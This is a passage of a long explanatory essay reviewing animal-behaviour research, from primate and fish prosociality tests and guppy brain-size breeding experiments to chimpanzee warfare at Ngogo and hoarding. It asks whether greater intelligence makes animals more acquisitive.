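This is one of the clearest published links between brain size and behaviour, though birds complicate it. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. The ravens did as well as chimpanzees, unlike the four large-brained parrot species that did badly.

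In a typical delay test, an animal chooses between two pieces of food now and six pieces later, and the experimenter adjusts the delay until the animal chooses each option about equally often. *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (Rosati et al., 2007) found that chimpanzees would wait about two minutes for the larger amount and bonobos a little over one minute. *Evolutionary Pressures on Primate Intertemporal Choice* (Stevens, 2014) compared waiting times in 13 primate species with a phylogenetic regression. A combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long a species would wait, but relative brain size did not. Because the four traits were combined, the result does not show that brain size explains the longer waits, and long-lived animals may have other reasons to be patient.

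Patience in these experiments is a way to get more, so it doesn't show that an animal is less greedy. The chimpanzee that waits two minutes gets six pieces of food instead of two. An animal goes round to the open end of the tube to reach the food inside. Self-control raises the resources an animal gains per unit of energy, so if a species evolved more of it and changed in no other way, the total resources it takes would probably rise.

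*When Sharing Becomes Survival* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees gathered round a bowl of yoghurt with a lid that stayed open only while at least one stick held it up. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* (2026) reports that groups of four kept the yoghurt available for longer than pairs did, and that cooperation was strongest when the highest-ranking chimpanzee held back. A high-ranking animal that leaves the last stick in place keeps the yoghurt available to everyone, including itself.

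Restraint would be better evidence of a less acquisitive goal if the animal gave up food and gained nothing later. Most experiments on helping do not require that sacrifice, but they test whether an animal wants anything for others.

### Giving food to others

In the prosocial choice task, an animal pulls one of two trays. Both bring it the same amount of food, but one also brings food to a partner. The animal gives up nothing by choosing the tray that feeds both, so it should prefer that tray if it cares even slightly about its partner. Researchers also run control trials in which the partner is absent or cannot reach the food, because an animal may be drawn to the tray with more food on it regardless of who gets to eat it.

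The group service test uses a single tray, and the animal that operates it gets nothing. The helper pulls a handle and must keep holding it while another member of the group takes the food, or the tray slides back out of reach. Helping takes a little effort, and the helper has only one piece of food to think about.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation* (2014), Judith Burkart and colleagues gave the group service test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. They found that the best predictor of helping was how much care infants receive from group members other than their mothers, including fathers and non-parents such as older siblings. Marmosets and their relatives scored high on both care and helping. So did humans, while chimpanzees scored far lower on both, as Burkart and van Schaik (2020) note in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*.

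A marmoset's brain weighs about 8 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that helping increases with intelligence. It suggests that a motive to feed others evolves in species whose way of raising young depends on it. Humans are both highly intelligent and unusually dependent on shared childcare, so someone who compared only humans and chimpanzees could easily mistake an effect of childcare for an effect of intelligence.

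In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance and proactive prosociality*, Burkart (2015) looked for the same link within a single species, using 49 marmosets from 11 family groups. Marmoset groups usually contain a breeding pair and several helpers, and a female helper may try to breed in competition with the dominant female. In groups with more adult female helpers, members provided less food for one another. Among male helpers, those with more experience of rearing infants gave more.

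Some results don't fit the pattern of more helping in species that share the care of their young. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments that found no helping in meerkats or cotton-top tamarins, which both share this care. Other experiments have found helping in long-tailed macaques, which do not. Many of these studies used different apparatus, so their results are harder to compare than those from the 15 species that took the same test.

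Burkart and van Schaik also asked whether marmosets intend to help. In the group service test, marmosets kept holding the tray until another marmoset had taken the food. In a test with pairs, when a partner failed to take food that the helper had pulled within its reach, the helper looked at or searched for the partner. Adults shared more food with young marmosets when they were alone with them than when other group members were present, the opposite of what we would expect if they shared to impress others. These findings suggest that helpers wanted the other animal to eat and did not simply enjoy pulling.

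Helping does not seem to require a mammal's or bird's brain. In *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care* (2021), Satoh, Bshary and colleagues adapted the prosocial choice task for convict cichlids, small fish that pair up to raise their young. A male got the same food in either of two compartments, but choosing one of them also dropped food into the tank next door. From the third day onwards, a male whose mate was in that tank preferred the compartment that also fed her. When the tank was empty, males chose at random.

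The males also fed an unfamiliar female if their own mate was out of sight. But if the neighbour was a rival male, or an unfamiliar female while the mate was in view, they chose the compartment that left the neighbour without food, even though they gained no extra food themselves. A small fish can therefore have one motive to feed its mate and another to deprive its competitors. Satoh and colleagues conclude that helping does not depend on highly advanced thinking.

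Some of the cleverest animals have been less helpful. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015) gave ravens bottle tops that the birds could trade with an experimenter for dog biscuit. In the main test, only the bird in the next compartment could make the trade, so the first raven had to pass the bottle tops through the wire mesh. Across the tests, eight ravens received 320 bottle tops and passed on 16. When the next compartment was empty, they pushed 13 through the mesh. When they could trade for themselves, they handed 318 of 320 to the experimenter.

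Massen and colleagues also report that several experiments with chimpanzees found no helping when the animals were offered two trays of visible food. Experiments that used tokens, or a partner that needed help to reach something, did find it. Verspeek and colleagues tested a group of 13 zoo bonobos, a species with a reputation for gentleness and generosity. In the prosocial choice task, the bonobos chose the shared tray 53% of the time when a partner could benefit and 49% when nobody could. In the group service test, they delivered only 8 of 350 grape halves, and three animals under eight years old made all the deliveries.

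### Whether the animals understand the task

A bonobo that leaves its partner without a grape may not care about the partner, or it may not understand what the handle does. In *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) complain that many researchers let animals experience the outcomes of their choices without testing whether the animals understood them. According to Burkart and Rueth (2013), even preschool children failed the prosocial game used with primates because it demanded too much attention.

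More training does not necessarily solve the problem, because it can make an indifferent animal look generous. In one earlier study, bonobos chose the shared tray in about 79% of trials with a partner and about 84% of trials without one. Verspeek and colleagues think training had probably taught those bonobos to choose the tray with more food.

Verspeek and colleagues first tested the bonobos' understanding by letting each one reach the food at both ends of the trays. Only the seven that took the fuller tray in at least eight of ten trials went on to the choice task. Passing this test showed that they could tell which tray held more food, but not that they realised a partner would eat the extra piece. Several bonobos also preferred one of the two handles wherever the food was, which could have hidden a weak preference for helping.

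The group service test is simpler, and the adults still gave nothing. Three of them pulled the handle a few times but let go before anyone could take the grape. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that the adults, unlike the younger animals, may have had enough self-control to stop once they saw that another bonobo would benefit. If this speculation is right, self-control made the adults less generous.

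Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025), in *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, tried to avoid the problem with an apparatus that goats operated by climbing, which they already do. When a goat climbed onto a platform, its weight lowered a food dispenser to other goats on the far side of a fence. Ten of 12 goats learned to use the platform without training, and they used it more when the dispenser held food than when it was empty. But only the full dispenser came with a flashing light and motor noise, and the goats may just have been excited about food. Even an easy task needs a control that changes only whether another animal can benefit.

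Misunderstanding does not explain the overall pattern well, though it could explain why a particular species failed. If understanding were the main obstacle, the species best at using apparatus should have helped most. Chimpanzees ought to understand a sliding tray at least as well as marmosets and much better than cichlids.

A better defence of the link with intelligence is that food tests measure the wrong kind of help. Helping an animal with a problem it cannot solve alone may require understanding its goal. Verspeek and colleagues note that researchers have found sustained help of this kind only in species such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. Intelligence may therefore let an animal help in more ways without making it care more. For example, a marmoset might want to help a companion with a complicated problem but not know how.

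Food may also be an unusual thing for apes to give. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (Benozio, House and Tomasello, 2023) cites a review reporting that wild animals that return favours mostly exchange grooming, support and tolerance rather than food. In the paper's own experiments, great apes did not give food spontaneously. But when an ape believed another had deliberately given it food, it gave food back about 75% to 80% of the time, roughly as often as young children did. This looks more like returning a favour than a general wish for others to eat.

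### Taking less from a friend

We can learn little about acquisitiveness from the prosocial choice task, because the helper eats the same amount whichever tray it pulls. In *Chimpanzees Steal Less From Their Friends and Expect Them to Do the Same* (2026), Ritov and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would take less food for themselves if the victim was a friend.

The researchers watched 26 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda for more than 800 hours and recorded which animals groomed one another and stayed close together. In the experiment, one chimpanzee had access to a tray with three pieces of pineapple, and another in a separate room could pull the tray away with a rope. Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) reports that when nobody was at the tray, every chimpanzee pulled the rope in every practice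 trial. The animals evidently understood how the rope worked and wanted the fruit.

*Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends* (Bassi, 2026) reports that chimpanzees stole 70% of the time when the other chimpanzee at the tray was a non-friend and 61% of the time when it was a friend. Each chimpanzee faced both friends and non-friends, so the difference does not come from comparing greedy individuals with generous ones. Victims were more upset at first when the thief was a friend, but they calmed down sooner.

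This is better evidence of a less acquisitive choice than anything from the delay tests, because a chimpanzee that left the rope alone got no pineapple in return. But the effect is small. The chimpanzees still stole from their friends in most trials, and friendship lowered the rate by only nine percentage points. A chimpanzee might also spare a friend as a means to other benefits, since friends groom it and back it up in fights. Kindness to friends also does not extend to outsiders, as chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours.

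An experiment on a single species also cannot show whether a cleverer chimpanzee would steal more or less. To find out, researchers would need to compare animals that differ in brain size but are otherwise as alike as possible.

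## Breeding experiments with larger-brained fish

Chimpanzees and marmosets differ in diet, lifespan and how they raise their young as well as in brain size, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences affects what they want. Breeding animals of a single species for larger or smaller brains removes most of the other differences. The biologists Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden have done this with guppies and tested the descendants' appetite, exploration, stress and learning.

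### Why breeding can test cause

Unlike a comparison of species, a breeding experiment changes brain size directly. The researchers choose parents by brain size alone, regardless of how much the fish explore, and keep all the fish in the same conditions. If the descendants of large-brained parents explore more, breeding for brain size changed exploration, unless the difference arose by chance.

Because each line descends from a limited number of fish, a gene that makes guppies bold could become common in one line by chance. The Swedish team therefore ran the experiment in three separate stocks, or replicates, each with one line bred for larger brains and one for smaller. Even so, if luck alone decided which line was bolder, the large-brained line would be bolder in all three stocks one time in eight.

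Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth*. Each stock began with 75 breeding pairs. Because a guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each parent by how far its brain weight was above or below the weight expected for its body length, and added the two parents' scores to rank the pairs. Offspring of the top 25% of pairs founded the large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom 25% founded the small-brained line. In later generations the researchers bred from the 30 highest-scoring pairs in each large-brained line and the 30 lowest-scoring pairs in each small-brained line, and never mated full siblings.

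After two generations, the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*). Adult body size did not change.

However, the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males, and National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains* reports that they had 19% fewer offspring. Breeding for one trait often changes others, because the genes involved may have several effects or sit close to genes that affect other traits. The experiment can show that selection for larger brains changes a behaviour, but the cause could still be a smaller gut or a different metabolism.

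### Whether the larger-brained fish are more intelligent

The first learning test used cards with two or four symbols. The researchers put one card at each end of a tank and gave food only at the end with the number the fish was learning. They then showed the cards without food and recorded which end the fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but large-brained males did no better than small-brained males.

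In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that this showed better cognition. One of their objections was that large brains need more energy, so large-brained females might have been hungrier, fed more during training and had more chances to learn. Their stronger motivation would then have looked like greater intelligence. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food during the experiment and that all of them ate every day. This rules out the possibility that some fish never fed, but they could still have differed in how eager they were.

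Motivation matters in these tests. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* that large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was access to females instead of food.

The advantage was smaller in a harder test. Boussard and colleagues trained 96 large- and small-brained females to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach food, then swapped the rewarded colour ten times. An animal that understands that the colours swap should adjust faster each time. Neither group did, and both made more errors as the swaps went on. Brain size also made no detectable difference to learning the first colour, with large-brained females choosing correctly 98% of the time on the last day and small-brained females 93%.

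But large-brained females relearned faster within each swap. They also made more errors on the first trial after a swap, which Boussard and colleagues take as a sign that they remembered the old rule better. The large-brained fish therefore seem to learn somewhat better, without having a new kind of ability. That makes them a reasonable test of whether a modest gain in intelligence changes goals.

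### Appetite

The feeding experiment tested whether large-brained guppies eat more to make up for having smaller guts and brains that need more energy. The researchers put ten adults in each of 12 tanks. Once a day for ten days, they gave each tank of females 800 small pellets and each tank of males 100, then counted what was left after half an hour. The fish usually stopped eating after about four minutes. The females ate about half of their pellets and the males less than a third, so the food supply did not limit how much they ate.

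| Average pellets eaten per fish per day | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 46.7 (standard error 7.3) | 37.4 (standard error 7.3) |
| Males | 3.1 (standard error 0.3) | 2.9 (standard error 0.3) |

Large-brained females ate 25% more on average than small-brained ones, but the effect of brain size was not statistically significant (P = 0.34), and Kotrschal and colleagues conclude that appetite did not differ. With two sexes, two brain sizes and three replicates, each average in the table comes from only three tanks. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the females, treating their two averages as independent and allowing for the small number of tanks, runs from 15 fewer pellets to 34 more. The data are therefore compatible with large-brained females eating 40% less than small-brained ones, or 90% more.

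This is weak evidence that appetite stayed the same, and it does not support the idea that more intelligent animals want less. If a larger experiment found that large-brained females eat more, the extra food might be fuel for the brain. The test also measured only the total each tank ate, not how long the fish spent looking for food or whether some drove others away from it. It therefore provides little evidence about the share of their effort that fish put into getting food, and no evidence about rank.

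Growth is indirect evidence of whether the fish got enough food. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained females over their first ten weeks, which Kotrschal and colleagues estimate could delay their first breeding by a week. But the young fish in that test got a fixed amount of food, so they could not have eaten more even if they wanted to.

*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, by Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), describes a separate experiment in which males had more food available. After four weeks in all-male groups with as much food as they could eat, large-brained males were heavier for their length than small-brained males, so their larger brains did not leave them with fewer resources. They may have eaten more, digested their food better or used less energy.

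### Exploration, stress and new food

The clearest behavioural differences come from *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, in which Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) filmed 72 guppies, one at a time, for 15 minutes each in a bare round arena 22 centimetres across. A frightened guppy swims fast and straight, often in circles along the wall. As it calms down, it slows and its path starts to wind. The researchers measured exploration by how quickly the path became more winding.

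Large-brained fish of both sexes slowed down and began to wander sooner than small-brained fish. In the fitted model, turning per centimetre rose by about 28% in large-brained fish and 21% in small-brained fish with each doubling of time in the arena. Large-brained females also spent more time in the exposed centre, which the researchers counted as boldness, but large-brained males did not. Tests of sprinting and endurance found no link between brain size and swimming ability, so better swimming does not explain the results.

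The reported P-values, all below 0.0001, probably overstate the certainty of the results. They come from about 3,000 readings of 20 seconds each, taken from only 72 fish. The researchers were comparing how quickly fish calmed down, but their model apparently didn't account for individual fish calming down at different rates, only for some being more active than others throughout.

In another test, fish spent half an hour confined in a small beaker under bright light. Large-brained fish produced less of the stress hormone cortisol, although unstressed fish from the two groups had similar levels.

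Given the cortisol result, the large-brained fish may have explored sooner because they were less afraid. A fish that calms down sooner will wander sooner even if it is no more curious. Kotrschal and colleagues similarly propose that large-brained fish need less time to assess a new place or deal better with threats. If so, greater intelligence removed an obstacle to exploring without adding a motive. The experiment supports a causal link between brain size and exploration, which species comparisons only suggest, but it doesn't show that the fish value exploring for its own sake.

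The large-brained fish were also slower to accept a new food. The researchers offered a sinking pellet once a day for a week to 48 guppies that were used to flakes and brine shrimp. Under the fitted model, a typical small-brained female would eat from the pellet about 90% of the time and a large-brained one 78%. For males, the figures are 42% and 22%. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained fish had formed a stronger feeding routine and took longer to break it. They could also have been warier of the pellet, or less hungry.

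The reply to Healy and Rowe reports what seems to be the female half of the same test. In those 24 females, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant (P = 0.176). The new-food result is therefore not very secure, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if larger brains made guppies quicker to value new things.

### Predators and companions

Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which helps them judge how dangerous it is but sometimes gets them eaten. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) tested 336 guppies, alone or in groups of two or four, with a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, a natural predator. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections than small-brained females. Brain size had no detectable effect in males.

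The same females that seemed bolder in an empty arena were more cautious around a model predator, at least when alone or in pairs. In groups of four, large-brained females soon lost their caution and used the model as shelter. Van der Bijl and colleagues suggest that they could assess the risk better or needed less information to do so. That would be a change in means, since the fish would still be trying to stay alive, only more efficiently. The change may also help them survive. In another experiment, large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones in a seminatural environment with predators.

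As a control, each group of fish also spent 20 minutes with an upside-down blue coffee mug. Large- and small-brained fish did not detectably differ in how they used the space around it. The mug is arguably a better test of curiosity than the empty arena, because it gave the fish something new to approach.

In *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, De Meester and colleagues (2025) gave 48 fish a choice between a companion they had lived with for at least a year and a stranger. The fish preferred the companion, regardless of brain size. The researchers designed the experiment to test recognition, so it might not have detected a difference in the desire for company in general. But they cite earlier work that found no difference in shoaling between the lines.

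A separate breeding programme selected guppies for the size of the telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain involved in decision-making and social behaviour. After five generations, its volume differed by about 10% between the lines. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2024), in *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, filmed 120 shoals of eight fish and found no significant difference in how close together they swam, how fast they moved or how far they stayed from the centre of the arena. But *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that the lines differed in how quickly they made decisions. Here too, researchers found a change in how well the fish dealt with a threat, but none in how strongly they were drawn to one another.

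### How far the results extend

None of these experiments measured play, helping, or fighting over food or territory, so most of the motives that would make a guppy's goals richer or more acquisitive remain untested. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the conclusions beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

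The difference in brain size is also small compared with the differences between species. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Tripling a guppy's brain would take eight successive increases of 15%, and the breeding programme achieved roughly one. Boussard and colleagues suspect that an increase of this size is too small to produce the differences in learning strategy found between species, and the same could be true of goals.

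The experimenters also selected for brain size alone. In the wild, the conditions that favour a larger brain may also favour new motives, as shared childcare seems to have favoured helping in marmosets. The guppy experiments cannot rule out such a trend, because they test only whether goals change as a by-product of a larger brain. The by-products found so far look more like calmness and caution than new goals.

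## Field observations of territory, killing, hoarding and animal customs

A guppy in a laboratory tank has no land to win and no neighbours to drive out, so evidence about territorial motives comes mostly from field teams that have followed the same wild groups for years. Unlike a breeder, a field team cannot change one trait and hold the rest constant, but it can observe what animals do when land, food and mates are at stake.

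### Land and killing at Ngogo

The best-documented conquest by wild apes took place at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where researchers have followed a community of chimpanzees almost daily since 1995. Between 1998 and 2008 these chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

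*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares births and infant deaths before and after the chimpanzees expanded their territory. The second period begins eight months after the chimpanzees first used the new land, to allow for the length of a pregnancy.

| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
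| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant dies before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Having more females of breeding age cannot fully explain the rise in births, because birth rates at given ages rose too. Wood and colleagues estimate that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as before (95% interval 1.3 to 4.0). Infant deaths do not explain the rise either. They can raise the birth rate, because a female chimpanzee that loses an infant tends to conceive again sooner, but fewer infants died in the later period. That period also did not have more females that were able to conceive and had no young infant. The monthly share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before it, so the rise probably did not come from a run of good fruit years, which could have fed everyone better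 without any conquest.

The result comes from one community and one expansion, with no comparison to a similar community that didn't expand. It is also unclear how the killing helped. The new land brought more food and less crowding, but the Ngogo chimpanzees had also just killed many of the outsiders nearby, and outsiders are a major cause of infant death among chimpanzees.

Killing neighbours therefore seems to have benefited the community, including the killers, since males of the community fathered all its infants. Such an advantage is an ultimate, or evolutionary, cause of the behaviour, and it doesn't establish what a male on patrol wants. He may want the fruit trees across the border, or he may just be hostile to outsiders and gain the land as a by-product. Later events at Ngogo fit hostility better.

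### A war between former companions

For two decades the Ngogo chimpanzees had formed loose clusters, chiefly a Western and a Central one, whose members groomed, patrolled and mated with one another. 404 Media's *World's Largest Group of Chimps Waging Deadly 'Civil War,' Scientists Discover* reports that the anthropologist Aaron Sandel noticed a change on 24 June 2015, when Western chimpanzees heard Central ones nearby and fell silent. Normally the two parties would have screamed a lot when they met and then groomed. This time the Western chimpanzees ran away and the Central ones chased them.

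By 2018 the clusters were separate groups. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years members of one group attacked the other 24 times, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers came from the smaller Western group, which had 83 members to the Central group's 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. The true toll may be higher, because another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*.

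Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports a death rate in the Central group equivalent to 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median for killing between groups in other chimpanzee populations. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* cites earlier estimates from nine communities, which ranged from 69 to 287.

Sandel and colleagues attribute the split to a breakdown of relationships. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, and some of those males may have linked the two clusters. A new alpha male took over the next year. The order of events supports this account, because the clusters were already avoiding each other in 2015 and the middle of their shared range became a border only later, by 2017. Sandel told Mongabay that food was probably not in short supply, though he called this an initial hunch.

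Michael Wilson, a primatologist who did not take part in the study, wondered what first made the relationships shift and suggested competition over territory or rich feeding areas. Down To Earth's *When bonds break* notes that fruit at Ngogo is abundant overall but varies with place and season. The community was also exceptionally large, having grown from 154 members soon after the conquest of 2009 to about 190 when it divided. The births that followed the first war may therefore have helped cause the second.

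A similar split at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s also followed the deaths of males that had linked two clusters. Primatologists have argued ever since about whether the killing there was natural, because people had fed the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, which nobody did at Ngogo.

If relationships broke down first, the Western chimpanzees were attacking animals that had become outsiders, and need not have been short of land. Their motive would then not be an acquisitive drive, though the harm to the victims would be much the same.

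Chimpanzees have also killed gorillas. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered the gorillas and killed an infant each time. The chimpanzees may have been hunting or attacking competitors for food.

### Bonobos, orangutans and elephants

Bonobos are closely related to chimpanzees and have brains of similar size, but they don't wage this kind of warfare. If intelligence caused it, bonobos should wage it too. Neighbouring bonobo groups often spend days together, groom one another and share food, particularly when food is plentiful.

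The first known death came in August 2024, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male attacked a mother from a neighbouring community near a fruiting vine. Soon afterwards, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother then took the infant and handled her roughly, and she fell from a tree twice. The siblings' mother carried the infant until she died the next day, and carried the body for two more days. Gareta García and colleagues regard the death as a by-product of the attack, since they saw none of the attackers target the infant.

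Bonobos do compete hard for rank. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,786 conflicts between males and females in six wild communities. Females won 61% of them, although males are larger. The figure varied from 18% in one community and year to 100% in another, and it was higher where females formed coalitions more often. These coalitions targeted males 85% of the time. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* describes a brutal group assault on one male.

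Male bonobos may fight more often than male chimpanzees. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees. The bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and in aggressive acts with physical contact 3.0 times as often. In both species, males that used more physical aggression mated more.

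Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees fight less within their group than male bonobos do because they have more to lose. A chimpanzee's opponent can call on allies, and the males need one another to defend the territory. Male chimpanzees had a coalition partner in 13% of the aggressive acts they started, compared with 1% for male bonobos. If this explanation is right, chimpanzees fight less within their community partly because they fight with other communities.

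Other comparisons have had different results. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, found no overall difference in aggression between the species in 22 zoo groups, but wide variation between groups of the same species. They also cite a comparison of two other wild communities in which the male chimpanzees used more physical aggression than the male bonobos. The rate of everyday fighting seems to depend heavily on the community, but the difference in killing between the species is much more consistent. A common explanation is that bonobos live where food is more abundant and evenly spread, and where no gorillas compete for it.

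Male orangutans on Borneo hold no territories. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) reports on 15 years of fieldwork at Tuanan. In about 100,000 hours of following orangutans, observers saw only 132 contests in which they could identify both males. Dominance between two fully developed males could change within a short time, and it was a poor predictor of which males fathered offspring. On Sumatra, however, several field teams have described male dominance that stayed stable for years.

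Male orangutans live alone, range over thousands of hectares, and can avoid one another by listening for long calls that carry more than a kilometre. They have few contests, but they can seriously injure each other when they do meet. At another Bornean site, 81% of males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, according to *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*.

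Males also coerce females. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* reports that males that had not developed cheek pads forced copulation in 17% of their associations with females at a Sumatran site and 7% at Tuanan. Lethal fights between females are very rare. *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec, Kunz and colleagues, 2016) reports the first in more than 26,000 hours of observation. In that fight, a male ally of the attacker inflicted the fatal injuries.

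Elephants don't defend territories either, but African elephant families do have ranks. Wittemyer and Getz (2007), in *Hierarchical dominance structure and social organization in African elephants, Loxodonta africana*, recorded 419 contests between females of different families in northern Kenya. Families with older matriarchs generally outranked the others, regardless of the size of the matriarch or her group. Wittemyer and Getz suggest that elephants' cognitive abilities and the danger of fighting an elephant both help to produce this ranking. An animal that remembers losing to a rival can give way next time instead of fighting. Intelligence would then make competition for rank less violent without making elephants want resources such as water any less.

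Female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka have much weaker dominance ranks than female elephants in Kenya. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) reports 75 dominance interactions among 74 females in Sri Lanka in six years, compared with 264 among 66 females in Kenya between 2001 and 2003. The Sri Lankan females had a weak order by age and no clear order among families. The Sri Lankan park gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year and the Kenyan reserves 350, so the Sri Lankan elephants have more food and can more easily leave a quarrel.

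Elephants of the same species can be much more quarrelsome elsewhere, even where food is plentiful. At Kabini in southern India, a reservoir shrinks in the dry season and exposes a strip of grassland less than 15 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, found that females there clashed more often with females of other clans than with those of their own. In a neighbouring forest, researchers had followed three clans for three years and seen one contest between clans. The grassland held more grass than the forest, and elephants crowded onto it.

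How much animals fight over food seems to depend on whether some can keep others away from the good food. *Rates of agonism among female primates* gives this as the general expectation. A rich strip of grass is worth fighting over, but food spread through a whole forest is not. Elephants at Kabini fight more than elephants in the forest next door, but presumably have the same brains, so intelligence cannot explain the difference.

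### Killing in other mammals and in ants

Four kinds of animal are too few to show a trend. For *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence* (2016), José María Gómez and colleagues compiled records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of each species' deaths caused by its own members. They found such killing in about 40% of species.

They then used the mammal family tree to estimate the share in extinct ancestors. It was about 0.3% for the ancestor of all mammals, 2.3% for the ancestor of primates and tree shrews, and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes. Brains grew along much of this path, while the estimated share rose and then fell slightly. Close relatives had similar levels of violence, and social, territorial species killed more than solitary ones without territories.

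Gómez and colleagues did not test brain size, so their study can't settle whether intelligence affects how violent mammals are. But the top of their list is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes mammals much more or much less violent. Meerkats, which are small mongooses, had the highest share of deaths caused by their own species, at about 19%. The figures, like records of play, also depend on how closely people have watched each species.

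Groups of banded mongooses, relatives of meerkats, fight pitched battles with each other. In *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal*, Johnstone and colleagues (2020) found that in Uganda, females in heat often lead their group into a rival's territory and mate with the rival group's males while the males fight. Their pups then have fathers from outside a rather inbred group, but the females' own males suffer most of the injuries and deaths. An observer who saw only the battle might think the groups were fighting over land.

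Encounters between groups of colobus monkeys in Ghana are rarely as deadly, but they are seldom friendly. *Foraging benefits of winning intergroup encounters in colobus monkeys* reports that at least one member of a group was aggressive in 72% of its meetings with other groups.

Ants fight much larger territorial wars than any ape. Argentine ants in southern California belong to a few enormous supercolonies, whose workers accept one another and attack workers from any other. *When Supercolonies Collide* (Thomas et al., 2006) estimated that about 15 million workers died in six months of fighting along the borders between them. The ants recognise enemies by smell, so an animal needs very little intelligence to distinguish members from outsiders or to die fighting over territory. Chimpanzees may add planning and alliances, but this kind of conflict is much older than large brains.

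### Storing food

Hoarding animals gather more than they can eat, which looks purely acquisitive, but how much a species hoards has little to do with its intelligence. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, yet a colony in a cold climate may need 20 kilograms of honey to get through the winter. Harvester ants fill underground chambers with seeds. Many rodents, including squirrels, hamsters and kangaroo rats, also store food.

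Some clever birds hoard far more food than others. Clark's nutcracker, a North American member of the crow family, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and digs many of them up months later. Jackdaws, which belong to the same family, store very little, as do most parrots. Chickadees, nuthatches and acorn woodpeckers store food, though their brains are much smaller than a parrot's.

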